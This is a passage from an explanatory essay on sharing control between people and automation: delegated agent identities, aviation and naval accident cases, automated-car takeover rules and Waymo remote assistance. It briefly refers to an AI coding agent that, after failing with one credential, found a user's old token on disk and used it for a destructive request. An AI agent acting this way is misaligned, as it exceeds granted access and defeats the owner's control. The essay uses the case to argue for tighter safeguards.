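The accounting system can't help either. It can't distinguish her requests from the agent's, so it can't let her send invoices freely while holding the agent's for approval. Railway had the same problem. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the agent's request as it would have honoured one from a deployment script. Nothing in the published command showed that an agent had sent it.

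Sharing a login is still reasonable for some work. An agent that fills in a form in the user's browser while she watches needs her session, and an agent that only reads a timetable has little to misuse. Sharing becomes a problem when the agent works unattended or can do something the user would later have to explain.

### Access under the agent's own name

The alternative is *delegated access*, in which the agent has its own identity and acts for the user with only the permissions she has approved. An extension of OAuth from 2020, Token Exchange, lets a token name both parties:

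```json
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The first line identifies the person whose account is affected, and the second identifies the party acting. A service that reads both can record that the agent sent an invoice for the bookkeeper, hold it for her approval, and refuse the agent's next request without affecting her session. If the token contains only the first line, the service can identify only the bookkeeper, and the agent is impersonating her.

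| | Shared login | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the agent's access | Locks the person out too | Affects only the agent |
| Entry in the log | The person | The agent, acting for the person |
| Permissions | Everything the person may do | What she has approved |
| Special rules for agents | Impossible | Possible |

Microsoft offers companies such identities under the name Entra Agent ID. Each agent gets its own entry in the directory that holds the employees' accounts, so an administrator can disable the agent without disabling anyone else. The delays described above may still apply to access tokens the agent already holds. The separate agent accounts on Windows apply the same idea to a single computer.

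Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also favour separate identities. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, recommends giving an agent its own identity, distinct from that of the person who launched it, with permissions specific to its task. He would also route the agent's calls through a gateway that checks for unusual patterns, such as repeated permission denials. At PocketOS, a gateway might have detected that the agent had just failed with one credential and switched to another, provided the request went through it.

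Even without such a system, a customer could approximate a separate identity by giving the agent its own user account. According to Railway's guide, a project member with the Editor role can deploy software and change settings but can't take destructive actions such as deleting a service or the whole project. A token created in an account with that role should carry only an Editor's rights. The guide doesn't list volumes among its examples, so a careful owner would first test whether the token can delete an empty one.

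Railway prefers that agents use its server for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to services. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent can't go rogue there because it has only a fixed set of tools. More importantly, an agent with this connection can still find an old account token on the disk and send its own request, as Cursor's agent did.

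No form of separate identity stops an agent from using a person's credentials if it can read them. The PocketOS agent used a token that belonged to Crane, so giving it its own account would have changed nothing by itself. The agent also has to run where it can't read the person's credentials, for example in a container that holds only the files for its task.

### What separate identities cost

Someone has to create each identity, set its permissions, and update them when the task changes. This is routine for a company with a few long-running agents, but for a person who wants a hotel booked this evening, it takes longer than the booking itself. She will probably choose the widest permission to avoid being interrupted. Crane's token shows that even someone who builds software for a living can end up with overly broad permissions.

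Many services also give customers too little control over what an agent can do. A private customer of an airline typically gets one login and can't add an agent that may search flights but not cancel them. Services for developers can have the same problem, as Prisma's hosted databases do. Datta, a Prisma employee, explains that a credential for one of these databases allows its holder to read and change everything, because Prisma can't make it read-only or limit it to some tables. Giving an agent its own Prisma credential would make the agent easy to identify but wouldn't reduce the damage it could do.

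More identities also mean more credentials that stay valid after they're no longer needed. At Prisma, creating a new connection string doesn't disable the old one, so a user who thinks she has replaced the agent's credential may only have added a second valid one. In the IT Brew article, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a security company, advises organizations to start with an inventory of all their agents, because people won't revoke credentials they've forgotten.

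Sherlock's remedy is a credential that expires automatically, so that no agent runs forever. This works even if everyone forgets about it, but the credential can expire in the middle of a task. If it expires while the agent is copying customer records to a new database, some customers may end up in both databases and others only in the old one. The harness should therefore check whether enough time remains for the next step and, if not, ask the user for an extension before starting it.

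## Shared controls on aircraft and ships

A service can tell a person's requests from an agent's if they have separate logins, but a ship's rudder follows whichever command reaches it. Crews have long shared such controls with each other and with automatic systems, and when the sharing failed, investigators could often establish who was in control at each second. None of the accidents described here involved an AI agent. The automation was conventional software that did what its designers had specified, and on Air France 447 and the USS John S. McCain, crew members were confused about which of them had control. Accidents can show how a way of sharing controls fails, but not how often it does. Thousands of airliners fly with the same kind of sidesticks as Air France 447.

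### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The main source is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was flying, and the copilot in the left seat, who had 4,479, was monitoring.

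- **2:10:05** The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice has blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The right-seat pilot says "I have the controls" and raises the nose.
- **2:10:16** The left-seat pilot says that they have lost the speeds. He then notices that the aircraft is climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend.
- **2:10:51** The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The right-seat pilot keeps raising the nose.
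- **2:11:37** The left-seat pilot says "controls to the left" and takes control. His colleague takes it back almost at once.
- **2:11:42** The captain returns. Within seconds all the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops.
- **2:13:47** Both pilots move their sticks at the same time, and the right-seat pilot says "go ahead you have the controls".
- **2:14:28** The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea.

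A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Lowering the nose corrects this, but the right-seat pilot mostly pulled it up.

When the autopilot disconnected, it handed over control with almost no information about the aircraft's state. Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system reacted as designed when it rejected the airspeed data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The right-seat pilot therefore had to fly an aircraft that behaved differently from what he was used to, in turbulence and without reliable airspeed readings. BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed his excessive inputs to the startle effect and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". He announced that he had control, which established only who was flying.

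Disconnecting the autopilot is still defensible, because one that keeps flying on false readings can do more harm. A less abrupt design might hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power for a few seconds while alerting the crew to what had failed. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so even a brief hold might have helped, though engineers would have to test the design in turbulence.

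The captain also received misleading information. He entered the cockpit just before the stall warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the right-seat pilot later lowered the nose, the airspeed readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Anyone relying on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

### Unlinked sticks and the spoken exchange

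Each pilot of an A330 has a small sidestick. The sticks aren't linked, so moving one doesn't move the other. If both pilots use their sticks at once, the computers add the inputs, up to the limit of a single stick. For example, if one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out, and neither pilot can feel why the aircraft isn't responding.

Each stick also has a priority button that cuts out the other stick while the pilot holds it down. If both pilots press, the last one to press gets priority. If a pilot holds the button for about 40 seconds, he keeps priority after releasing it, but the other pilot can still cancel it with his own button. Because either pilot can take priority back, control could pass to the left seat at 2:11:37 and return almost immediately.

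BEA notes that neither pilot made a callout for these changes. The left-seat pilot had said "controls to the left", so BEA presumably means that he did not use the standard announcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) teaches pilots to exchange control in three spoken steps:

1. The pilot who is handing over says "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot takes the controls and says "I have the flight controls."
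3. The first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to check.

The first pilot keeps flying until the second step, so someone is always flying. The third step shows that the first pilot heard the answer. The exchange, which software engineers would call a handshake, takes a few seconds.

The crew's roles didn't make the exchange easier. The more experienced copilot sat in the left seat, normally the captain's, but the less experienced one was the captain's official relief and was flying. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* finds no sign in the transcript that the two ever clearly understood who was flying.

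When both pilots make inputs at the same time on an Airbus, lights flash in front of them and a synthetic voice announces "dual input". The warning signals the conflict but does not indicate who should let go. The pilots also have to hear it among other alarms, and a conflict over the controls is most likely when there are many alarms.

Designers have good reasons to leave the sticks unlinked. A mechanical connection adds weight and parts that can jam, and a jam on one side could block both. Separate sticks also let a healthy pilot disable the stick of a colleague who has collapsed against it. Because the aircraft adds the two pilots' inputs together, an instructor can make a small correction without formally taking over. This design suits a cockpit in which only one pilot flies at a time, which is how airlines train their crews.

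Linked controls do not prevent conflicts either, because two people who disagree, knowingly or not, can push against each other through the linkage. The Boeing 777 has two control columns that normally move together. According to Dubois, in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says*, an Air France 777 partly went out of control near Paris in April 2022 because its crew made opposing inputs as they broke off a landing.

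I therefore don't consider the sidesticks the main explanation for Air France 447, and neither did BEA. Its summary of the causes lists the lost airspeed readings, the inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognize the stall. Linked sticks might have let the left-seat pilot feel that his colleague was pulling back. But he had already noticed the climb and objected to it, and a clean handover would have helped only if he had then lowered the nose. BEA's 41 recommendations cover pilot training, the relief of the captain, cockpit ergonomics and other subjects, and Airbus has kept the unlinked sticks.

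### USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the American destroyer USS John S McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision. The destroyer's steering worked throughout, but nobody was steering. Control of the steering could pass between several stations, including the helm and the lee helm on the bridge and a station called aft steering. Most of the times below come from *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

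| Time | What happened | Who had the steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4:36 | The captain orders a change to backup manual mode | Helm |
| 5:20 | The crew begins moving the throttles to the lee helm, and the steering moves too | Lee helm, without knowing it |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | Lee helm, still without knowing it |
| 5:23:00 | Aft steering has taken over | Aft steering |
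| 5:23:15 | The helmsman takes the steering back | Helm |
| Shortly after 5:23:25 | Aft steering takes over again, and the rudder swings left | Aft steering |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide | Aft steering |

The captain had seen the helmsman struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time, so he sensibly gave control of the throttles to a second person. But the helmsman had been using some right rudder to counter the current. Once steering control had moved too, nobody applied that rudder, and the ship began to turn left.

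PassageMaker reprints the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. One is that the throttles for the two propellers were no longer linked when the captain ordered a lower speed. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn left even faster. No one noticed the mismatch for more than a minute, according to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post that summarizes the NTSB and Navy reports.

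The final change of control made things worse. According to Naval Safety Command, the aft station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder when it took over, and the sailor there didn't know. The Singapore report describes the 33 degrees as a deliberate steering test, but the NTSB calls the input inadvertent, which fits the Navy's version better. Control engineers avoid sudden jumps like this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the incoming control is first matched to the current setting. An agent causes the same kind of jump when it resumes with a click it planned before the user took over.

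### A backup mode without acknowledgement

In the ship's computer-assisted modes, two people at different stations had to act to transfer steering control. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau notes that this was by design.

A backup has to work when other equipment is broken, so aft steering can't wait for the bridge to acknowledge a transfer if fire has destroyed the bridge. eCFR's *Manual alternate control systems*, part of the American rules for automated systems on commercial ships, requires a manual backup that works after the primary control fails and can override automatic controls and interlocks.

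But the crew was using the backup when nothing was broken. The captain told investigators that he thought it gave more direct communication with the steering, and that other captains also preferred it. The *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* post describes the backup as the ship's usual mode, although the written guidance named computer-assisted steering as normal. Using the backup removed the protection against accidental transfers.

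The consoles could have given notice of the takeover even though it required no permission. If an alarm at both consoles had indicated that the lee helm now had the steering, the helmsman would have had less reason to report a failure. The alarm would not have slowed an emergency takeover, because nobody would have had to answer it.

The crew also had an emergency button that would have restored steering at the helm, and the NTSB concluded that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman believed the button would send control to aft steering. The officer in charge skipped the step of pressing it because she thought the system was still in backup manual mode, but the mode had changed. An override is easy to misunderstand when its effect depends on where someone presses it and the crew has not practised using it.

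The crew's preparation was poor in other ways. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and his qualification did not require him to show that he could transfer control. The written procedures did not explain how to do it. The 14 people on bridge watch had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the backup mode, which allowed unilateral takeover, as a contributing factor. The NTSB made seven recommendations, according to gCaptain. The one most relevant to control transfers was to issue permanent guidance to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which limits unilateral takeover to the situation that justifies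 it. In 2019 the Navy also decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners corrected an automatic system, which then repeated its action. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor reported that the main wing was meeting the air at a steep angle. Pilots can move the stabilizer themselves with an electric switch on the control column, which they call trimming. In its review of the aircraft, FAA (2020) describes how the two interacted when the sensor was wrong:

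1. MCAS moves the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. The pilot presses the trim switch to correct this.
3. The pilot releases the switch, which resets MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. If the pilots did not fully reverse a command, the next one made the aircraft even harder to hold level. Flight data that Ethiopia's accident investigators published in April 2019 show this in detail. In those data, a lower trim value means the stabilizer is pushing the nose further down.

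| Time (UTC) | What happened | Trim value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabilizer for nine seconds, from 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 5:40:12 | The pilots trim the nose up | 2.4 |
| 5:40:20 | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| 5:40:28 | The pilots trim the nose up | 2.3 |
| 5:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, which disconnect the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 5:40:41 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabilizer doesn't move | 2.3 |
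| 5:43:11 | The pilots briefly trim the nose up with the electric switch | 2.3 |
| 5:43:20 | MCAS acts again | 1.0 |

The recording ended less than half a minute later. The electric trim worked at 5:43:11, so someone must have reconnected the motor by then.

The pilots' actions also mattered. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the pilots on the Ethiopian flight left the engines at take-off power, and high speed makes the stabilizer harder to move by hand. On the Lion Air flight, the captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times when he handed control to the first officer. According to the Indonesian investigators, he had not explained how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer trimmed too little. The first officer knew he was flying, so correctly announcing the handover would not have told him how much to trim.

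Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had also not tested repeated false activations in a simulator, so it had never tested the assumption about pilots together with the reset.

The MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward than on the previous model, and in some unusual manoeuvres they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS was added to restore the required feel. An automatic reset is reasonable if the sensor is right, because a pilot who gets close to a stall twice needs the same help both times and shouldn't have to switch it on again. The reset became dangerous because the software could not distinguish a second real event from a sensor that was still wrong.

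### How the redesign limits MCAS

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, and a difference of more than 5.5 degrees disables MCAS |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Once per event, until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Authority | A further movement each time, whatever the stabilizer's position | A limit that leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |

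Boeing also added a monitor that compares the flight control computers and stops erroneous trim commands. Boeing's *737 Updates* says that MCAS now "activates only once", though it can activate again in a new event.

On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow revised instructions for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-out switches and still crashed. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, a requirement that is also useful to anyone designing a stop button.

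### The case for a latched override

MCAS treated the release of a switch as returning control to it. The pilots had released the switch because they had finished correcting the trim, not because they wanted the correction undone. A desktop agent that resumes after a minute without keyboard input treats inactivity the same way, even though the user may have stopped typing to phone someone about the agent's mistake.

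The cut-out switches were a latched override, and they worked. The third MCAS command on the Ethiopian flight had no effect while the trim motor was disconnected. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in that aircraft, switched off the trim motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The Ethiopian crew then had only a hand-operated wheel, which the first officer reported wasn't working. They couldn't restore their electric trim without also reconnecting MCAS to the motor. The bookkeeper who shares a password with her agent has the same problem, because disabling the password would lock her out too. A latch should therefore block only the automation and leave the person's own controls working.

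The redesigned MCAS is only partly latched. If the sensors disagree, the system stays off for the rest of the flight, and the crew sees an indication that it is off. But after an ordinary activation, a sensor reading releases the block without any action by a person. This is acceptable because the function has limited authority and a second sensor checks the first. An agent that has just deleted the wrong files has neither safeguard, so the user should release the latch herself.

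### From trained crews to users of software agents

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its crew works out who is flying, so the FAA's procedure for exchanging controls keeps the first pilot on them until the second has taken over. Work on a booking page can usually be paused. If it is unclear whether the user or the agent has control, the harness can block the agent and leave the page as it is, causing a short delay. Software agents can therefore follow a stricter single-controller rule than pilots can, except in tasks where stopping halfway does damage, such as moving a meeting.

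Some aircraft add the inputs from two pilots' sticks together, so half a pull and half a push cancel out. This method does not work for a person and an AI agent sharing an account, because a hotel booking for Friday and one for Saturday cannot be sensibly averaged.

The spoken handover of control can also work for AI agents if software performs it. Airline pilots practise it for years, yet the Air France crew didn't complete it under stress. A user who has never heard of it won't do better, so the harness should block the agent and then tell her that she has control. Other people with access need the same notice, just as the McCain's helmsman needed it.

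Training also affects how much designers can expect from a person. Professional pilots took longer to react than the three seconds Boeing had assumed, and drivers of automated cars can also be slow to take over. Someone who glances at an agent between meetings may need minutes. Limiting what the agent can do before they react helps more than a faster alarm.

Such limits are harder to set for agents. MCAS moved one surface in one direction, so engineers could calculate how much movement the pilots could still counteract. An agent with a shell, a browser and a mailbox has no single quantity to cap. A harness can cap some quantities separately, for example by allowing ten deletions or 50 euros of spending before asking the user again. It can also stop the agent from repeating an action the user has just reversed, which is the closest equivalent to the limit of one activation per event.

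Certification is the aviation practice that applies least to AI agents. The FAA spent more than 22 months and 60,000 hours reviewing the changes to the 737 MAX. OpenClaw's developers released their new stop phrases two days after Yue's post, and a user can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, so nobody could repeat an aviation review for every version. The latch and the limits should therefore be in the harness or the service, where developers can test them once and keep them when the model changes. Those tests should include several overrides in a row, since Boeing's omission of repeated activations shows how much developers can miss by testing only one.

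Aircraft's recording of control changes is easier to copy. Search teams raised Air France 447's recorders from the ocean floor almost two years after the crash, and investigators at BEA, the French air accident agency, could still time a change of control that lasted only a moment. A harness's audit log could let investigators do the same for agents if it recorded who requested each change of controller and when the change took effect.

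## Automated cars: takeover requests and remote assistance

An automated car may have to hand control to someone who was watching a film a moment earlier, whereas airline pilots practise handovers with each other for years. Manufacturers involve people in two main ways. Some cars need a driver behind the wheel who takes over when the car signals. In others, the driver's seat can be empty, and office staff respond to the software's requests for help while it keeps driving.

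### The driver in the seat

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches. A driver can use one only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

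The autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected at once. A lane keeping system normally has to go on driving while the driver gets ready:

1. The system recognizes that it will have to stop driving. The reason may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.
2. It issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
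3. Within four seconds it escalates the warning, which must by then include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
4. If the driver takes over, the system switches off.
5. If she doesn't respond, the system begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* at least ten seconds after the request. It slows down, turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop.

Before a planned event, the system has to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop in time even if nobody responds. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

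A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The table shows a car at this speed whose driver has fallen asleep, assuming that it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the manoeuvre should normally use.

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system asks the driver to take over | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | The warning has escalated | 144 m |
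| 10 seconds | The car may begin to brake | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | The car stands still | 524 m |

Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so faster cars must be able to move to the hard shoulder. The lane change normally can't begin in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. After the car has stopped, the driver has to restart it before she can use the system again. This latched override works against the automation and prevents a car from driving on after its driver has failed to respond.

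### What counts as overriding

The driver can override the system at any time, but the regulation distinguishes between overriding it and switching it off. An override is an input that takes priority while the system is still active:

| What the driver does | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel with more than a set force, for long enough | Gives way on steering |
| Brakes harder than the system | Gives way on speed and asks her to take over |
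| Presses the accelerator | May give way on speed, and asks her to take over |
| Does any of these while holding the wheel | Switches off |

The thresholds prevent a knee against the wheel from ending automated driving. The system may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

A driver who brakes without holding the wheel therefore controls the speed while the software still steers. Splitting speed and steering went badly on the USS John S. McCain because the crew didn't know who had control of the steering. In the car, the driver can at least see from the takeover request that she hasn't fully taken over. A browser agent could likewise give way when the user starts typing without pressing a takeover button, and ask whether she wants full control.

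### Hands on the wheel and understanding the road

Most drivers respond well within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent. The slowest drivers must have needed more time than these means suggest, and people in an experiment usually expect something to happen, so they may respond faster than drivers on the road.

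Drivers who have taken the wheel still need time to steady the car. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a driving-simulator study, reports that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilize the car's position in its lane. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds.

These two results measure different things, and neither directly measures whether the driver understands the situation. She may be holding the wheel and steering smoothly without having noticed a motorcycle beside her. The system can check whether her head or eyes point towards the road, but not what she has noticed. The regulation requires the car to help her see by controlling the wipers, lights and windscreen heating she needs to resume driving.

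Longer warnings would help when the system can foresee the problem, as it can with a motorway exit. When it can't, as is often the case with a load falling from a lorry, the car could keep its emergency braking ready for the first minute after a takeover. This would protect a driver who has control but doesn't yet fully understand the situation.

### Rules for cars without a driver

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules on 24 June 2026 for cars that don't need anyone in the driver's seat, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the car's automation does not create unreasonable risks.

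GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarizes a more detailed companion text. The manufacturer must show, using simulations, test tracks and real roads, that the car can perform the entire driving task, and must monitor and report on its safety after launch. The new approach relies less on fixed numbers such as ten seconds and more on the manufacturer's evidence. This suits cars that differ widely in design, but the result depends on how critically the authorities examine that evidence.

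The new UN Regulation, No. 185, also contains requirements for the fallback, which is what the car does when it can't continue. Negotiators were still amending these requirements between April and June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Regulation 157 remains relevant for cars with a driver. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they were already approved under Regulation 185.

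### How a remote helper answers a car

Taking the driver out of the car doesn't remove people from the operation. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, employs remote assistants who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that they don't watch the cars continuously. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, while it goes on making its own driving decisions.
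2. The software assigns the question to a free assistant with the right training.
3. The assistant looks at what the car sees and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the advice against its surroundings and accepts, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance staff in February 2026. Interiano (2026) replied for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writing that its assistants can only advise and that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's reply gives an example in which an assistant suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way.

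The same letter and Waymo's public statement contain these figures:

| Question | Waymo's answer in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty at any time | About 70 worldwide |
| Where they work | About half in the United States, half in the Philippines |
| Size of the fleet | About 3,000 cars |
| Median signal delay, one way | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Average time from question to answer | "A matter of seconds" |
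| How often cars ask | Not disclosed |

One assistant was on duty for about 43 cars, though some of those cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo says that a car resolves most of its questions itself before an assistant replies. Nobody outside the company can calculate how busy the 70 assistants are without knowing how many questions the cars send. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for declining to say how often their staff intervene.

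Waymo's staff can move a car only when it has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant in the United States can then prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. By February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. More often, staff suggest where the car should go. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

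Tesla allows its staff to do more. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a robotaxi that is standing still or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The speed is capped in case the takeover goes wrong. Tesla also says in its letter that the car must first grant access and that the software checks the quality of the connection.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so traffic had to wait by law. An empty Waymo car coming the other way initially stopped but then passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

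The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office doubts the industry's assurance that cars ignore bad advice, and this case supports that doubt. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. Here the car requested help because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car still controlled its steering and brakes, but the remote assistant's one-word answer determined whether it proceeded.

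A slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence seems unlikely to have contributed, though the report from Markey's office raises both possibilities. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driving licence, and only those in the Philippines have Philippine ones. A delay of 150 milliseconds matters little when both the car and the bus are standing still. The assistant may have had a poor view or made a mistake, but the NTSB's account doesn't establish which.

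The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could refer to either. Two separate questions would be clearer. A wrong "No" is also more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it could kill a child rather than delay the passengers by a minute. The car could therefore act on a single "Yes" but, after a "No", wait until a second assistant confirms the answer or it can see that the stop arms have folded. Drivers behind it would sometimes wait unnecessarily, which seems acceptable.

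In December, Waymo had already reported a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after earlier cases of its cars passing school buses. A software fix can improve how cars recognize a bus, but the January case also involved a person's answer. Investigators are also looking at later cases, including one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

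### When many cars ask at once

Three weeks before the Austin incident, Waymo's assistants couldn't answer the cars' requests fast enough. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some sent requests for an assistant to confirm that they could go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

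Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account:

- **12:00 PM:** The first signals go dark. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble.
- **About 5:00 PM:** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. Some cars wait at dark intersections.
- **About 5:55 PM:** Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the work of parking cars or calling them back to the depot.

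Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

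Even so, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Stopping may be safest for a car's passengers but still endanger other people.

Suppose 100 cars ask for help at the same moment, 20 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants clear the backlog in five rounds, so the last 20 cars get their answers after 150 seconds. In total, 40 of the 100 cars wait at least two minutes.

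That is the best case, because no new requests arrive. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. As long as fewer than that arrive, the time to clear the backlog is roughly:

minutes to clear = waiting requests / (answers per minute − new requests per minute)

| New requests per minute | What happens to the 100 waiting cars |
|---|---|
| 0 | The queue clears in 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | It clears in 10 minutes |
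| 40 | It never gets shorter |
| 50 | It grows to 650 within 55 minutes |

A fleet can be close to the limit without anyone noticing, since 30 requests a minute are manageable but 50 are not. Requests also lead to more requests, because waiting cars cause congestion that other cars need help with, and a car that has just been helped may need help again at another dark traffic signal a block later.

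If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 free assistants could have answered them all in about six minutes, at 30 seconds per request. The delays lasted much longer, so requests must have kept coming, answers must have taken more time, or fewer assistants must have been available.

The deeper cause was that a car that had asked for confirmation at these signals stayed where it was until someone replied, although Waymo tells the senator that its cars resolve most questions by themselves. The request worked like an approval gate on a software agent, which can hold an action forever if nobody decides. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

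Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". That fairly describes the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, although the rule that made cars wait was part of the design. Stanford CIS also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an assistant who deals with one car at a time may free the wrong one first.

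### Reducing the number of questions

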